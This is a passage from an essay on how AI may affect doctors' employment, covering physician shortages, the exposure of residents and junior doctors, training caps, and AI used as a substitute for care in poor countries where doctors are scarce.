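There is little sign so far that AI has made it harder for doctors to find work. Applications to American medical schools for 2025–2026 rose by 5.3%, the largest gain in a decade, according to *Doctor shortage looming* (2025), a repost of an Axios article. In Doximity's 2026 pay report, more than 80% of physicians said the workforce shortage had affected their practice (Becker's *How the workforce shortage is affecting physicians in 10 stats*). About 59% of health executives say specialist doctors are the hardest clinical job to fill, according to Becker's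 *The current state of the physician workforce* (2026), which also notes that hospitals are finding ways to recruit without raising pay. These figures mostly reflect decisions people made before the strongest current models existed, so they are weak evidence about the next ten years.

If AI makes doctors more productive, Dranove expects health systems rather than doctors to capture most of the gain, for instance by using better quality scores to negotiate higher payments from insurers (Kellogg Insight). If AI moves the work to nurse practitioners instead, Dranove and Garthwaite think the value could go to the owners of the AI, the clinics or the patients.

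Junior doctors are more exposed to automation than senior doctors. As in Gans's model, protecting the senior job can eliminate the junior one. A senior radiologist who must sign every report keeps the job, while the program writes the first draft that a trainee used to write. Junior doctors could also lose the work of writing discharge summaries, conducting first interviews with patients and holding the camera during an operation.

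The customer-support and bookkeeping examples suggest that an ordinary employer would stop hiring beginners if AI could do their work. Hospitals can't stop entirely, because doctors must complete a residency, three or more years of supervised work after medical school, before practising independently. The United States had about 159,000 residents in 2023. They work up to 80 hours a week for a fraction of a qualified doctor's pay. If AI does their routine work, hospitals may keep the posts but gain less from filling them. Medicare, which already subsidises residencies, might then have to pay more for the same number.

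Residents might also learn more if they spent the freed hours with patients. According to *Have Doctors Given Up Doctoring?* (Magee, 2026), Rachael Bedard, a physician who wrote about AI and medical training in the *New York Times* in September 2026, thinks it would be "impractical and counterproductive" to train doctors without AI. But a resident who has never written a discharge summary unaided may not notice what AI has left out of one.

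If the country came to need fewer doctors, it could reduce their number without dismissing many. In 2021, 42% of active American physicians were 55 or older (AAMC). About 34,200 new doctors start work each year, roughly 3.5% of the total. Cutting entry by a fifth for 15 years would leave about 100,000 fewer doctors, or a tenth of the profession. As with the telephone operators, young people would have fewer openings, but unlike the operators, most older doctors could keep their jobs.

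If a cut in training places proved wrong, it would be hard to undo. In 1997, when many experts still expected a surplus of doctors, Congress capped the number of residents that Medicare would pay each hospital to train. It has since added some posts, but the cap still limits training. A student who starts medical school in 2027 won't practise independently before 2034 and may work until about 2070. Forecasts of what AI will do in 2034 aren't good enough to justify closing medical schools or doubling their places.

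### Where the alternative is no doctor

In most rich countries, AI competes with a doctor the patient could eventually see. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 3 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, according to the Global Burden of Disease study. The American states with the fewest doctors per person have about 18. An elasticity of demand is of little use in a region as short of doctors as sub-Saharan Africa, because patients there would use far more care than the existing doctors could give.

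The right comparison for an AI program is whoever treats the patient now. Das and colleagues (2012) sent actors with rehearsed symptoms to health providers in India. In rural Madhya Pradesh, 67% of the providers in the sample had no medical qualification. Correct diagnoses were rare, and qualified providers followed the recommended steps only slightly better than unqualified ones. Even a mediocre program could improve on this, as long as it didn't give false confidence to someone who would otherwise have travelled to a hospital.

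Poor countries have also divided the physician's job further than rich ones, and with less opposition. Clinical officers in several African countries perform caesarean sections. Wilson and colleagues (2011) pooled six studies of about 16,000 women and found no significant difference in deaths of mothers or babies between operations by clinical officers and by doctors. Wound infections were more common when clinical officers operated. The studies were not randomised, and doctors may have taken the harder cases.

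Where doctors are scarce, the weak point of an AI program is how many patients it escalates to them. Suppose 10,000 people with 3 doctors between them each consult a program twice a year. If it escalates 28% of consultations, as Utah's renewal program did, each doctor receives about 1,870 extra patients a year, or seven or eight every working day, in addition to hospital patients who can't wait. At 5%, each would receive little more than one a day. A program for a country with so few doctors has to resolve far more cases on its own, which means accepting errors in cases that a richer country would pass to a doctor. Regulators who copied American or European rules on supervision would in effect ban such a program.

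Patients also need more than advice. In Kenya and Nigeria, language models improved clinicians' notes and plans much more clearly than they improved patients' health. A correct diagnosis of heart failure does little good if the clinic has no medicine to treat it. Money also limits how many doctors are employed. Kenya has had trained doctors out of work while its public hospitals were short of staff. A government that can't pay the doctors it has trained might use cheap AI as a reason to hire even fewer, which would leave the hospitals that receive referred patients worse off.

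England's ten-year plan aims to rely less on recruiting health workers from abroad, and larger medical school classes in the United States could reduce the demand for immigrant doctors there. If AI reduced demand further, more doctors might stay in the countries that trained them, but only if someone there could afford to employ them.
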